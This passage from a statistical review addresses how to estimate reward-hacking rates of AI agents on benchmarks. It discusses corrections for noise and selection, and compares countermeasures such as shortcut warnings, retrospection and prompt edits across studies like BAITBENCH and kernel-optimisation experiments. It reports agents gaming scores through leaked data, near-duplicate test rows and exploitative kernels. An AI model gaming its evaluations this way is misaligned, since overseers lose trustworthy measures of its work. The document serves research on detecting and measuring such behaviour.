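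With 1,000 runs, a researcher can estimate that slope fairly well, but not around an exploit that measures 40 with no other run near it. If the fitted curve continues the bell shape of the ordinary runs, with a variance of 50, the slope at 40 is −0.8 and the formula gives 20, as the normal prior does. If the curve flattens out there, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 40. The estimates for such isolated runs, which matter most in a study of hacking, therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve.

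Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, found this weakness in genetic data. They tested corrections on simulations and six real datasets, using a second half of each real dataset to check the results. On the real data, the original version of this method sometimes failed to lower estimates. Fitting smoother curves helped somewhat.

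Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before trusting empirical Bayes or the similar methods they tested. Independence matters as much as the number. In one diabetes dataset, 31 variants passed the threshold, but only two were left after the researchers removed variants that people tend to inherit together. Nearly all of the 31 had larger effects in the second half of the data, and every correction the researchers tried on the full set gave worse estimates than no correction. Likewise, forty runs in which the same agent finds the same trick may be closer to one signal than to forty, as may forty gains measured against the same unlucky baseline reading.

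### From corrected gains to a corrected count

Shrinkage corrects the size of each gain, but a hacking rate needs a count. If the average gain is zero, multiplying every measured gain by one half leaves exactly the same runs above zero, so the rate doesn't change at all. If the average is negative, the pool does shrink. A run's expected true gain is then positive only if

measured gain > −average gain × (1 − reliability) / reliability

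With an average gain of −3 points and a reliability of one half, a run has to measure above 3.

It's better not to sort runs into gains and non-gains at all. Each run with a measured gain can instead count as the probability that its true gain is above zero. In the three-group example, 30% of all runs have a true gain. Given the measured gain, the probability is:

| Measured gain | Probability of a true gain |
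| --- | --- |
| 5 | 30% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 12 | 88% |

Over the 643 runs that measured above zero, these probabilities add up to about 293, which is the number of those runs with a true gain. Inspection found 98 hacks in the pool. Dividing by 643 gave a hacking rate of 15%, whereas 98/293 gives 33%, the correct figure. (Every exploit in the example raises the score. If some don't, the hacks in the numerator need the same weights.)

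This calculation used the true mixture of groups, which a real study would have to estimate. *False discovery rates*, a paper on empirical Bayes methods for large numbers of tests, explains that the approach is attractive because its estimates stay valid for any subset that someone picks after seeing the data. It also warns that the approach's usefulness depends on recovering the distribution of true effects from noisy measurements, which is notoriously difficult. To make this easier, the paper assumes that the distribution has a single peak. A cluster of exploits all worth about the same would add a second peak and violate that assumption.

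If many runs have true gains of half a point and the noise is 5 points, the data can't distinguish those runs from unchanged ones. The estimated number of true gains above zero then depends mostly on the prior. Counting only gains above some useful size, such as 3 points, makes the estimate less sensitive to the prior.

### When a study publishes only the gains

All of these methods need the measured gains of the runs that failed as well, because they have to know what the whole population looks like. Many papers report only the runs that passed a threshold. The usual tool in that case is *conditional likelihood*. It asks which true gain makes the published reading most probable, given that the reading had to pass the threshold to be published. For a reading *x*, threshold *c*, noise σ and possible true gain μ, the likelihood is

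φ((*x* − μ)/σ) / (σ × [1 − Φ((*c* − μ)/σ)])

The term in brackets is the chance that a run with true gain μ passes the threshold. A computer tries different values of μ and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) made this approach popular in genetics, partly because the method needs only the published estimate and its standard error.

With noise of 3 points and a threshold of 5, the results are:

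| Published gain | Corrected gain |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.8 |
| 6 | −2.2 |
| 5.5 | −12.0 |

This method hardly changes large gains, such as an exploit worth 40 points, but it goes badly wrong near the threshold. It turns a published gain of 5.5 into a loss of 12, and the corrected value falls without limit as the reading approaches 5. A run with a true gain of 6 would usually measure well above 5.5 if it passed the threshold. A run with a large true loss would almost never pass, but when it did, it would measure just above 5. A reading of 5.5 therefore fits a large true loss better, and the formula has no prior to account for how rare such lucky runs are.

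In this region, small errors in the noise estimate change the corrected gain a lot. The published gain of 6 points becomes 0.6 if the noise is 2.5 points and −5.4 if it is 3.5. A count of true gains based on these corrected values would therefore reflect errors in the noise estimate.

Forde and colleagues found that conditional likelihood performed poorly for this reason. At the strict threshold geneticists normally use, it gave worse estimates than no correction in most of their simulated settings. In five of the six real datasets, at least one of its three versions did worse than the raw estimates. Some versions average the corrected and uncorrected values, which moderates the extreme results.

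The formula must also match how the study selected its results. Genetic studies select strong effects in either direction. For example, *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* uses a version with both tails in the denominator. For the published gain of 6, the two-tailed version gives 2.1, while the one-tailed version gives −2.2. A metric that counts only score gains needs the one-tailed version because it selects in one direction.

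The method also fails when a search keeps the best of many attempts, because the formula accounts for the threshold but not for the choice among attempts. Suppose an agent writes 20 kernels that are all as fast as the original, times each once with 1% noise, and reports the fastest if its measured speedup exceeds 1.02×. The correction lowers a reported speedup of 1.03× only to 1.025×, though the true speedup is 1.00×.

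### The gain of a single winner

When the losing candidates are known, *inference on winners* gives a range for the winner's true score. The crudest method is to calculate an interval for every candidate, wide enough that all of them are right at once 95% of the time, and use the winner's. With 20 candidates and independent normal errors, each interval extends 3.02 standard deviations on either side of the measured score, compared with 1.96 for a candidate that wasn't selected by its score. If the best of 20 kernels measures 1.025× with 1% noise, the ordinary interval runs from 1.005× to 1.045× and seems to show a real speedup. The wider interval runs from 0.995× to 1.055×, which includes 1×, so it doesn't rule out that there was no speedup.

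Some corrections treat every candidate as a serious rival, including hopeless ones. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a "zoom correction" that focuses on the candidates that could plausibly have won. For each possible true score of the winner, it checks whether the measured scores are compatible with that score, and widens the interval only as much as the close rivals require. The method needs a bound on how large each candidate's error can be, but allows the errors to depend on each other in any way. When the winner is far ahead, the interval returns to the ordinary 1.96 standard deviations.

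With 19 rivals tied behind the winner, the basic version doesn't raise the lower end of the interval until the lead exceeds about 12 standard deviations, which is 12 percentage points at 1% noise. Most legitimate speedups would therefore get no benefit, while a 374× exploit would get an ordinary interval. This suits a hacking study because the method, unlike shrinkage, never pulls an extreme gain towards the other results.

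An older approach works out how the winner's score would be distributed given that it won. Zrnic and Fithian note that the resulting intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, and that their expected length is infinite. They also describe a hybrid by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, which first makes simultaneous intervals for all candidates, then conditions on the winner having won and on its true score lying inside its simultaneous interval. This prevents the widest intervals. The hybrid requires normal errors and a good estimate of how they vary together.

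These methods could reduce the number of false gains. If a study counted a kernel as a gain only when the whole interval lay above 1.00×, a search over 20 unchanged kernels would produce a false gain about 2.5% of the time, compared with 37% for a single run under the 1.02× rule with 1% noise. However, the best kernel would have to measure at least 1.03× to count, so the study would also miss small exploits.

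Xu and colleagues correct a leaderboard's top score by subtracting an estimate of its inflation. They estimate the inflation with a *bootstrap*, which imitates new data by drawing from the old, in this case random sets of the benchmark's own tasks. In tests on split benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes a similar method in genetics that repeats the selection on resampled people and re-estimates each effect on the people left out.

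The bootstrap requires every candidate's result on every task. It also assumes a fixed set of candidates, but agents write each program after seeing how the last one scored. This does little harm with kernel timings, because the machine produces new noise each time. But if the same visible tests are reused, a later program can contain the answers to all of them, and resampling the tests will then give the same high score every time.

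### The total of many selected gains

Companies run into the winner's curse when they test changes to a website on random groups of users, an A/B test, and launch the changes that do well. The measured effects of the launched changes add up to more than the company actually gains. Lee and Shen studied this total in 2018. For normal noise, the expected excess is

sum over all runs of σ × φ((*c* − true gain)/σ)

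where *c* is again the threshold for selection. The sum includes the runs that failed, since each of them could have passed by luck. Nobody knows the true gains, but putting the measured gains in their place gives a rough estimate.

In the three-group example with a threshold of zero, the 643 selected runs have measured proxy gains totaling about 4,410 points. Their true gains total 2,930, so the excess is 1,480. The rough estimate of the excess, 1,140, is too small because measured gains are more spread out than true ones, so fewer runs appear to be close to the threshold.

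This correction suits the surviving share, which is a ratio of totals. The selected runs gain 1,950 points on the true objective.

| Proxy total used | Surviving share |
| --- | --- |
| As measured | 44% |
| After the rough correction | 60% |
| True | 67% |

The correction recovers about two thirds of the error without requiring a prior or a decision about which runs were lucky. But it can't be turned into a hacking rate, because one exploit worth 100 points has the same effect on the total as ten worth 10 each.

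### Correcting the rate itself

A hacking label is a diagnostic test with errors, and epidemiologists have a standard formula for such tests. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-hacks that the rule labels as hacks, and the sensitivity is the share of real hacks that it catches. If the measured hacking rate is 45%, the false-positive rate is 25% and the sensitivity is 90%, the corrected rate is (0.45 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or about 31%.

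Placebo runs of the unchanged baseline can supply a false-positive rate. A study can sometimes add them even after the agents' programs are gone, because they don't require those programs. The sensitivity has to come from known exploits, such as ones the researchers planted. Planted exploits may be easier to catch than the ones an agent invents, which would make the assumed sensitivity too high and the corrected hacking rate too low.

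The correction makes the result much less certain. If the 45% comes from 100 runs, its 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Dividing by 0.65 increases this to 15. If the 25% comes from 60 placebo runs and the 90% from 50 planted exploits, including their sampling errors raises the margin to 19 points. The corrected rate is then 31%, give or take 19 points, compared with 45%, give or take 10, before the correction. The true rate could plausibly be anything from 11% to 50%. The formula returns a negative number when the measured rate is below the false-positive rate.

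A bigger danger is using a false-positive rate from the wrong kind of run. The non-hacks in a pool of gains include both unchanged programs that scored higher by chance and legitimate improvements, and the rule may flag these two groups at very different rates. Suppose it flags 40% of the unchanged programs and 10% of the improvements. An even mix gives the 25% used above.

| Source of the false-positive rate | False-positive rate | Corrected hacking rate |
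| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged programs only | 40% | 10% |
| Even mix | 25% | 31% |
| Honest improvements only | 10% | 44% |

A study that used only placebo runs would report 10%, less than a third of the correct figure. The relevant mix is that of the programs in the pool of gains, and searching shifts it towards unchanged programs. Estimating this mix requires the probabilities of a true gain from the earlier calculation, or similar ones.

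In the three-group example with a threshold of zero, the rule flags half of the unchanged runs and half of the hacks. The label therefore doesn't separate these two groups, and is informative only because it rarely flags honest improvements. The false-positive rate over all non-hacks in the pool is 33%. Correcting the measured 35.5% for these error rates gives 15%.

That 15% is the correct share of hacks among the 643 *measured* gains, and it matches the figure from perfect inspection. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the labeling errors but leaves the lucky runs in the denominator. To get the 33% among true gains, a study has to make both corrections by multiplying 15% by 643 to get 98 hacks, then dividing by the 293 runs that probably have a true gain.

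With real data, this calculation is sensitive to noise. It depends on the 2.5-point difference between 35.5% and 33%, but with 643 runs the measured rate alone has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Raising the threshold first would make the label far more informative.

### When the true objective is itself a prediction

When the true objective can't be measured, it is risky to predict it instead, for instance with a model trained on the few kernels that somebody tested in real training runs. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show why in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They study decisions such as which city to send a refugee to. Researchers fit a model to past cases, use it to find better decisions, and then use a model again to estimate the improvement. In 53 of 55 such papers from the journal *Management Science*, researchers evaluated their results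 with a model.

The papers defended this in four main ways: the model predicts well and gives stable results, the original data came from random assignment, the type of model is flexible enough to include the truth, and they used separate halves of the data for choosing and evaluating. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when all four hold. They then simulated refugee placement in which no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range in published work.

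One of their examples has no noise. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.9, then drops back to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited perfect data, has a slope of 9.5. Its typical error over all doses is only 1.8, but its highest predicted benefit is 9.5, at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves give the same line.

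The same thing can happen with a model that predicts training speed. It may be accurate for ordinary kernels but wrong about a strange one that returns its input unchanged. An agent's search favours strange kernels when they score well, so the model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the kernels the search selects. The predicted true objective would then rise along with the proxy score, and the hack would not be counted.

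Bastani and colleagues say that existing corrections for the winner's curse work well when someone chooses from a finite set of options and has an unbiased estimate for each. Repeated timings of 20 fixed kernels meet that condition, but predictions about untested kernels don't.

Where possible, they prefer methods that use only observed outcomes and give more weight to cases that were less likely to be observed. A hacking study could do this if it tested all of its top-scoring runs in training and a random tenth of the others, counting each run in that tenth ten times. The tenth must be random, since choosing runs that looked suspicious would bias the rate again.

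### Which correction to try first

No published study appears to have applied any of these methods to a hacking rate, so any ranking of them rests on how they behave in other fields and in invented examples. The closest work is Hu and Tang's shrinkage and Xu and colleagues' bootstrap, which correct gains and leaderboard scores. Zhang and colleagues' SIREN needs a separate pool of questions, so it requires measuring again.

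The first step is to look for existing measurements that played no part in the selection. Logs often contain repeat timings, extra evaluations of the baseline, or scores on items that the search never used. Even a few of these are more useful than an elegant correction, because they don't depend on a prior.

If that isn't possible, a study with at least several dozen independent gains and records of the failed runs can fit a mixture model and weight each gain by its probability of being real. If it uses an outcome label, it should then apply the Rogan-Gladen formula, with separate false-positive rates for unchanged and improved programs. It should repeat the calculation with two or three priors and report all the answers, giving their range (for example, 10% to 44%) as the result.

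For a single striking gain, an interval that accounts for the number of candidates is safer than shrinkage. For the average gap or the surviving share, the correction to the total is enough. Conditional likelihood is a last resort for papers that publish only their successes, and even then it suits only gains that exceed the threshold by at least two standard deviations of the noise. A single normal prior is fine for ordinary gains but shouldn't be used for a suspected exploit.

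With fewer than about 30 independent gains, it's usually better to report the uncorrected rate with the noise floor beside it. A kernel study with 38 results, perhaps 25 of them gains, falls below that threshold.

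## Comparing models and countermeasures

Even if every score and label is correct, comparing models or countermeasures by the hacking rate among runs whose scores improved can rank them incorrectly. This happens when a model or countermeasure also changes how many runs improve their scores.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 runs to an ordinary prompt and another 100 to a countermeasure, such as a warning against shortcuts.

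| | Ordinary prompt | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest gains | 40 | 10 |
| Hacks | 40 | 20 |
| No gain | 20 | 70 |
| Hacks among all runs (joint rate) | 40% | 20% |
| Hacks among gains (conditional rate) | 50% | 67% |

The warning halves the number of hacks, but the conditional rate rises because honest gains fall by more than half. Someone who saw only that rate would think the warning had backfired. The joint rate alone isn't enough either, because a countermeasure that made the agent give up at once would bring it to zero.

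The same bias affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each hack in 20 of 100 runs, but one also raises its score honestly in 60 runs and the other in 10. Among runs with score gains, their hacking rates are 25% and 67%, and the whole difference comes from how good they are at the task.

### Why random assignment doesn't prevent this

Random assignment makes the two groups of runs alike, on average, before the countermeasure acts, which protects a comparison over all runs from selection bias. But the countermeasure can affect which runs show score gains, so the 30 runs with gains in one group may be quite unlike the 80 in the other.

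Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a hypothetical drug trial in which some patients die before their quality of life can be measured. One fifth of the patients would survive with or without the drug, and it raises their quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another two fifths survive only with the drug, with a score of 600, and one fifth survive only without it, with a score of 800. The rest die either way. Treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors 750. This comparison makes the drug look harmful to survivors' quality of life, although it helps everyone who would survive either way.

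In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed a remedy called *principal stratification*, which groups patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. In a hacking study, the four groups would be runs that would produce a score gain both with and without the countermeasure, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. A run's group doesn't depend on the condition it actually gets, so researchers can treat it like a characteristic fixed before the experiment, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. They would then compare hacking rates only among runs that would produce a score gain in both conditions.

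Nobody can observe these groups directly. Jiang and Ding (2020) point out in *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables* that the data can't determine the effects within them without further assumptions. A common one is *monotonicity*, which here means that the countermeasure never creates a gain that wouldn't have occurred otherwise. All 30 runs that gain with the countermeasure, 20 of which are hacks, would then also have gained without it. They would be among the 80 gains in the other column, but we don't know which 30 they would be.

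| Hacks among these 30 runs without the countermeasure | Rate without | Rate with | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 67% | +67 points |
| 15 | 50% | 67% | +17 points |
| 20 | 67% | 67% | none |
| 30 | 100% | 67% | −33 points |

All four rows fit the same published numbers. The third describes a countermeasure that stops 20 hacks and 30 honest improvements and leaves every other run unchanged. The second follows from another common assumption, *principal ignorability*. Here it means that a run that gains without the countermeasure is equally likely to be a hack whether or not it would also have gained with it. This assumption gives the same 17-point rise as the naive comparison, but it is doubtful for a countermeasure designed specifically to stop hacks.

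A false assumption can also give a precise but wrong answer. In Rubin's example, the data alone put the effect on patients who survive either way between −200 and 200. Adding monotonicity narrows this to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true value of 200, because some patients survive only without the drug. Monotonicity is also unlikely to hold for noisy gains. With a threshold of zero, a quarter of unchanged programs would by chance show a gain only in the countermeasure condition.

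Information from before the experiment is more useful. Rubin shows that a baseline measurement can reveal the groups if it predicts survival well enough. In a hacking study, researchers can also run the same task many times in both conditions. On tasks where nearly every run improves its score in both, keeping only the runs with gains removes hardly any, so the conditional rates are comparable, though perhaps only for tasks of that kind.

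Statisticians disagree about how useful principal stratification is. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that it estimates an effect for an unknown and possibly tiny or empty group, under assumptions that no experiment could refute. At a panel in the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar point about an HIV vaccine's effect on people who would become infected with or without it, saying that nobody knows who those people are. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which he had used for the planned main analysis of a major trial.

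Comparisons of hacking rates usually don't need a correction for selection bias, because runs without a gain still have labels and researchers can compare all runs. The bias is harder to avoid when measuring the surviving share of a gain, which is undefined for runs without a gain, just as quality of life is undefined for patients who have died.

### Runs in which the agent never started

*BAITBENCH* reports hacking rates both over all runs and over "engaged" runs, in which the agent logged at least one experiment. Like a score gain, engagement depends on what happens after the run starts, so counting only engaged runs raises the same selection problem.

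GPT-5.4's hacking rate is 50.0% both over all runs and over engaged runs, meaning those in which the model logged at least one experiment. Kimi K2.5's rate is 20.8% over all runs and 46.8% over engaged ones, because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. Both of Kimi's percentages correspond to about 37 hacks. Kimi therefore looks much less inclined to hack than GPT-5.4 when all runs are counted, but about equally inclined when only engaged runs are counted.

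The two models' engaged runs also come from different mixes of tasks. Half of the runs used a prompt that warned against leaked data and other shortcuts. With that prompt, Kimi logged nothing in any run of the task where test rows have near-copies in the training data. Most of the other agents hacked that task very often. Leaving it out lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 42%, below Kimi's engaged rate. Comparing the models task by task, over all runs, is clearer:

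| Task | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same entities appear in training and test data | 76% | 55% |
| Test rows have near-copies in the training data | 66% | 0% |
| There is nothing to learn | 8% | 8% |

Whether the 0% reflects good behaviour depends on why Kimi logged nothing. The stored records don't show whether Kimi made little effort or the company running the model returned an empty or truncated reply. If the cause was technical, the runs should be repeated, and until then the engaged rate is the better guide. If Kimi gave up, that is part of its behaviour, so the runs belong in the total.

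*BAITBENCH* also tested a countermeasure that affects engagement. Agents had to mark each experiment in their log as valid, invalid or unsure, with a short reason, and never keep one they had marked invalid. Four models did 71 runs with this instruction, each matched to an earlier run without it.

| Runs counted | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35 of 71 (49%) | 40 of 71 (56%) |
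| Engaged | 35 of 63 (56%) | 40 of 71 (56%) |
| All except Kimi's | 30 of 54 (56%) | 28 of 54 (52%) |

Across all runs, hacking seems to increase, but the increase comes entirely from Kimi, which logged experiments in every run with the instruction. The instruction may have made Kimi work harder and so given it more chances to hack, or the earlier runs may have failed for technical reasons. The instruction also changed the log, which is used to define an engaged run. *BAITBENCH* draws the safest conclusion, that this kind of reflection did not consistently reduce hacking.

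### Asking an agent to criticise its own search

In their workshop study, Zhao and colleagues tested a countermeasure they call *retrospection*. The agent reviews its attempts, code changes and scores, and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it concludes that it has, its later prompts include a warning saying so. The scoring stays the same.

Three versions triggered this review at random, with a 10%, 15% or 20% chance after each step. A fourth triggered it whenever the public score reached a new best. The table gives joint rates.

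| Retrospection | Kernels | ALE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On kernels, two versions lowered the rate by 17 and 19 points, and the other two didn't help. On the ALE-Bench contest problems, the version that did best on kernels raised the rate by about 21 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the trigger and doesn't carry over reliably between the two kinds of task.

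Part of the change may come from how many runs gain on the public score. Suppose 95% of kernel runs gain on the public score without retrospection, and 83% of those gains are hacks. If the reviews made the agent more cautious, so that only 74% of runs gained, the joint rate would fall from 78.5% to about 61% with no change in the conditional rate. Likewise, the rise on ALE-Bench could mean that more runs found a public gain of any kind. Knowing the share of runs with a private gain would help, because a good countermeasure should lower hacking without lowering that share.

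Retrospection could also change how much the search gains from noise. In the earlier example where one attempt in ten produces a working kernel at the original's speed, noise alone gives a joint rate of 50% after 100 attempts and 39% after 30. A countermeasure that led the agent to try fewer such kernels would therefore lower the measured hacking rate even if the agent never hacked. Noise can also trigger the fourth version, since a lucky reading can be a new best score.

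Testing four versions against the ordinary agent on two benchmarks gives eight comparisons. If no version had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level. Quoting the best versions' results also exaggerates their benefit because of the winner's curse.

Chance doesn't easily explain the kernel results if the runs are independent. Each version had 387 runs (43 tasks, three models and three runs of each), so the difference between two versions would have a standard error of only about 3 points. But runs on the same task are likely to have similar results, and an error in a workload's baseline training speed would affect every kernel tested in it. It's also odd that reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Three of the kernel rates are close to 80% and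 two are close to 60%, a pattern that could arise if the versions had different baseline readings. ALE-Bench has only ten problems, and the 21-point rise there is slightly less than three standard errors even if all 90 runs per version are independent.

The number of usable runs may also differ between versions. The five kernel rates average 72.1% and the five ALE-Bench rates average 49.0%, but the published overall rates are 73.8% and 46.8%. The averages would match the overall rates if every version had the same number of runs. If some runs failed and were dropped, and retrospection affected which ones, the comparison has another selection problem.

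Retrospection may still have reduced hacking on kernels. A new experiment would be a much stronger test if it included only the two promising versions, ran them on new tasks, and used the same baseline readings for every condition.

### The fall from 21 hacks to 12

Srikanth and colleagues tested 38 pairs of a kernel and a training context. Their starting agent hacked in 21 of them and their final agent in 12. They didn't choose the final agent for its low hack rate, so the winner's curse doesn't directly exaggerate the drop.

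If all the pairs were independent, the difference would be 24 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 22. An exact test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.06. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the agents really have the same rate.) But both agents worked on the same 38 pairs, so a better test looks only at the pairs whose label changed. The totals show a net change of nine, which can come about in different ways:

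| Hack to no hack | No hack to hack | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 12 | 0.16 |

With the labels for each pair, a reader could tell which of these is right.

Even this test assumes that the pairs are independent, which they probably aren't. There are three training contexts, so the 38 pairs may come from as few as 13 kernels, and one kernel with a lucky isolated timing can produce up to three false hacks. At the extreme, if the 38 pairs carry only as much information as 13 independent ones, the unpaired margin of error grows to 37 points. The comparison with the hand-engineered agent is even weaker, because the final agent had only three fewer hacks.

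Suppose the fall is real. It still has several possible explanations:

- **Fewer isolated speedups.** The final agent spreads its 20 steps over several strategies, whereas the starting agent keeps refining its best program, so the final agent may have found fewer speedups above 1.02×.
- **Fewer crashes.** Because crashes in training count as hacks, more robust code would lower the rate. This is useful, but it isn't the same as less cheating.
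- **Less luck.** In the earlier example with 1% timing noise, cutting the number of equally fast kernels from 20 to 10 lowered the false hack rate from 32% to 9%, about as much as the fall in the real experiment. The final agent's more varied search might produce fewer near-copies of the same kernel.
- **A reminder in the prompt.** Whenever the final agent writes code, its prompt says that a hidden test will score the solution and asks for robust approaches that generalise.

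The reminder would be a real way to reduce hacking, but a much simpler one than redesigning the agent. *BAITBENCH* gives a rough idea of its effect. There, a warning against shortcuts lowered hacking by 5 points in Gemini 3 Flash, the model Srikanth and colleagues used for the kernel tasks, with a 95% interval from a 2-point rise to a 12-point fall. So the reminder alone probably doesn't explain a 24-point fall, although the tasks and wording are different. Adding the reminder to the starting agent would test this directly.

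Srikanth and colleagues say that their rates don't show which changes to the agent caused the decline. The evidence also comes from one of their three completed self-improvement runs. Testing the final agents from the other two would show whether the decline happens again.

### What to report

The main comparison should include every run the researchers started, even those that crashed or in which the agent did nothing. They should rerun any that fail for technical reasons under a rule set beforehand. For each condition, they should report the joint rate and the numbers of proxy gains, hacks and honest improvements, so that readers can see whether a countermeasure reduces hacking or just stops the agent from improving anything.

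Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, report the proxy reward, the true reward and the hacking rate before and after a countermeasure, and plot each optimisation run separately. They used the prompt optimiser GEPA on tasks with exploitable rewards, such as quiz questions that sometimes reward a wrong answer given in a hint, then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. Deleting the instructions lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward.

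They measure the hacking rate over all test examples where hacking is possible. Whether it is possible depends on the example, such as whether the question contains a wrong hint, and not on what the model did, so the denominator is the same before and after. They also measure the share of hacks that a monitor can detect from the prompt or the model's reasoning, which can only include responses where the model hacked. They compare methods with similar hacking rates, which reduces the problem, though the hacks may still occur on different examples.

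Publishing both scores and the label for every run, along with the task and baseline, lets readers try other thresholds, calculate any of the rates used in this field and correct for noise, and the data takes little space. Placebo runs should use each condition's own search, because a countermeasure that changes the search also changes the noise floor.

Wherever possible, researchers should run both conditions on the same tasks and analyse the differences. *BAITBENCH* compared its two prompts using runs with the same model, task, dataset size and random seed. The judges gave clear labels to 552 such pairs:

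| | Hack with the warning | No hack with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hack without it** | 282 | 55 |
| **No hack without it** | 27 | 188 |

The warning therefore lowered the number of hacked runs by 28 across 552 pairs, or 5.1 percentage points. (Averaging the two judges over all runs gives 6.2 points.) Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give a margin of error of 5.8 points, enough to make the fall statistically insignificant. Using the pairs cuts the margin to 3.2 points. If about 15% of pairs change label, as here, about 110 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. Without pairing, the same chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would require about 390 runs in each condition.

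Confidence intervals should also account for runs that share a task or a baseline. *BAITBENCH* repeatedly resamples whole datasets, keeping all the models' runs on a dataset together, and recalculates the difference each time. A kernel study could do the same with kernels, or with training workloads if a shared baseline reading is the main concern. Three workloads, though, are too few for any statistical method to estimate well how the result would carry over to a fourth.

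Researchers should choose the threshold, the main rate and the comparison before they see the results, and say how many versions of a countermeasure they tried. If they pick the best of four versions, they should test it again on new runs and report that result as the countermeasure's effect.
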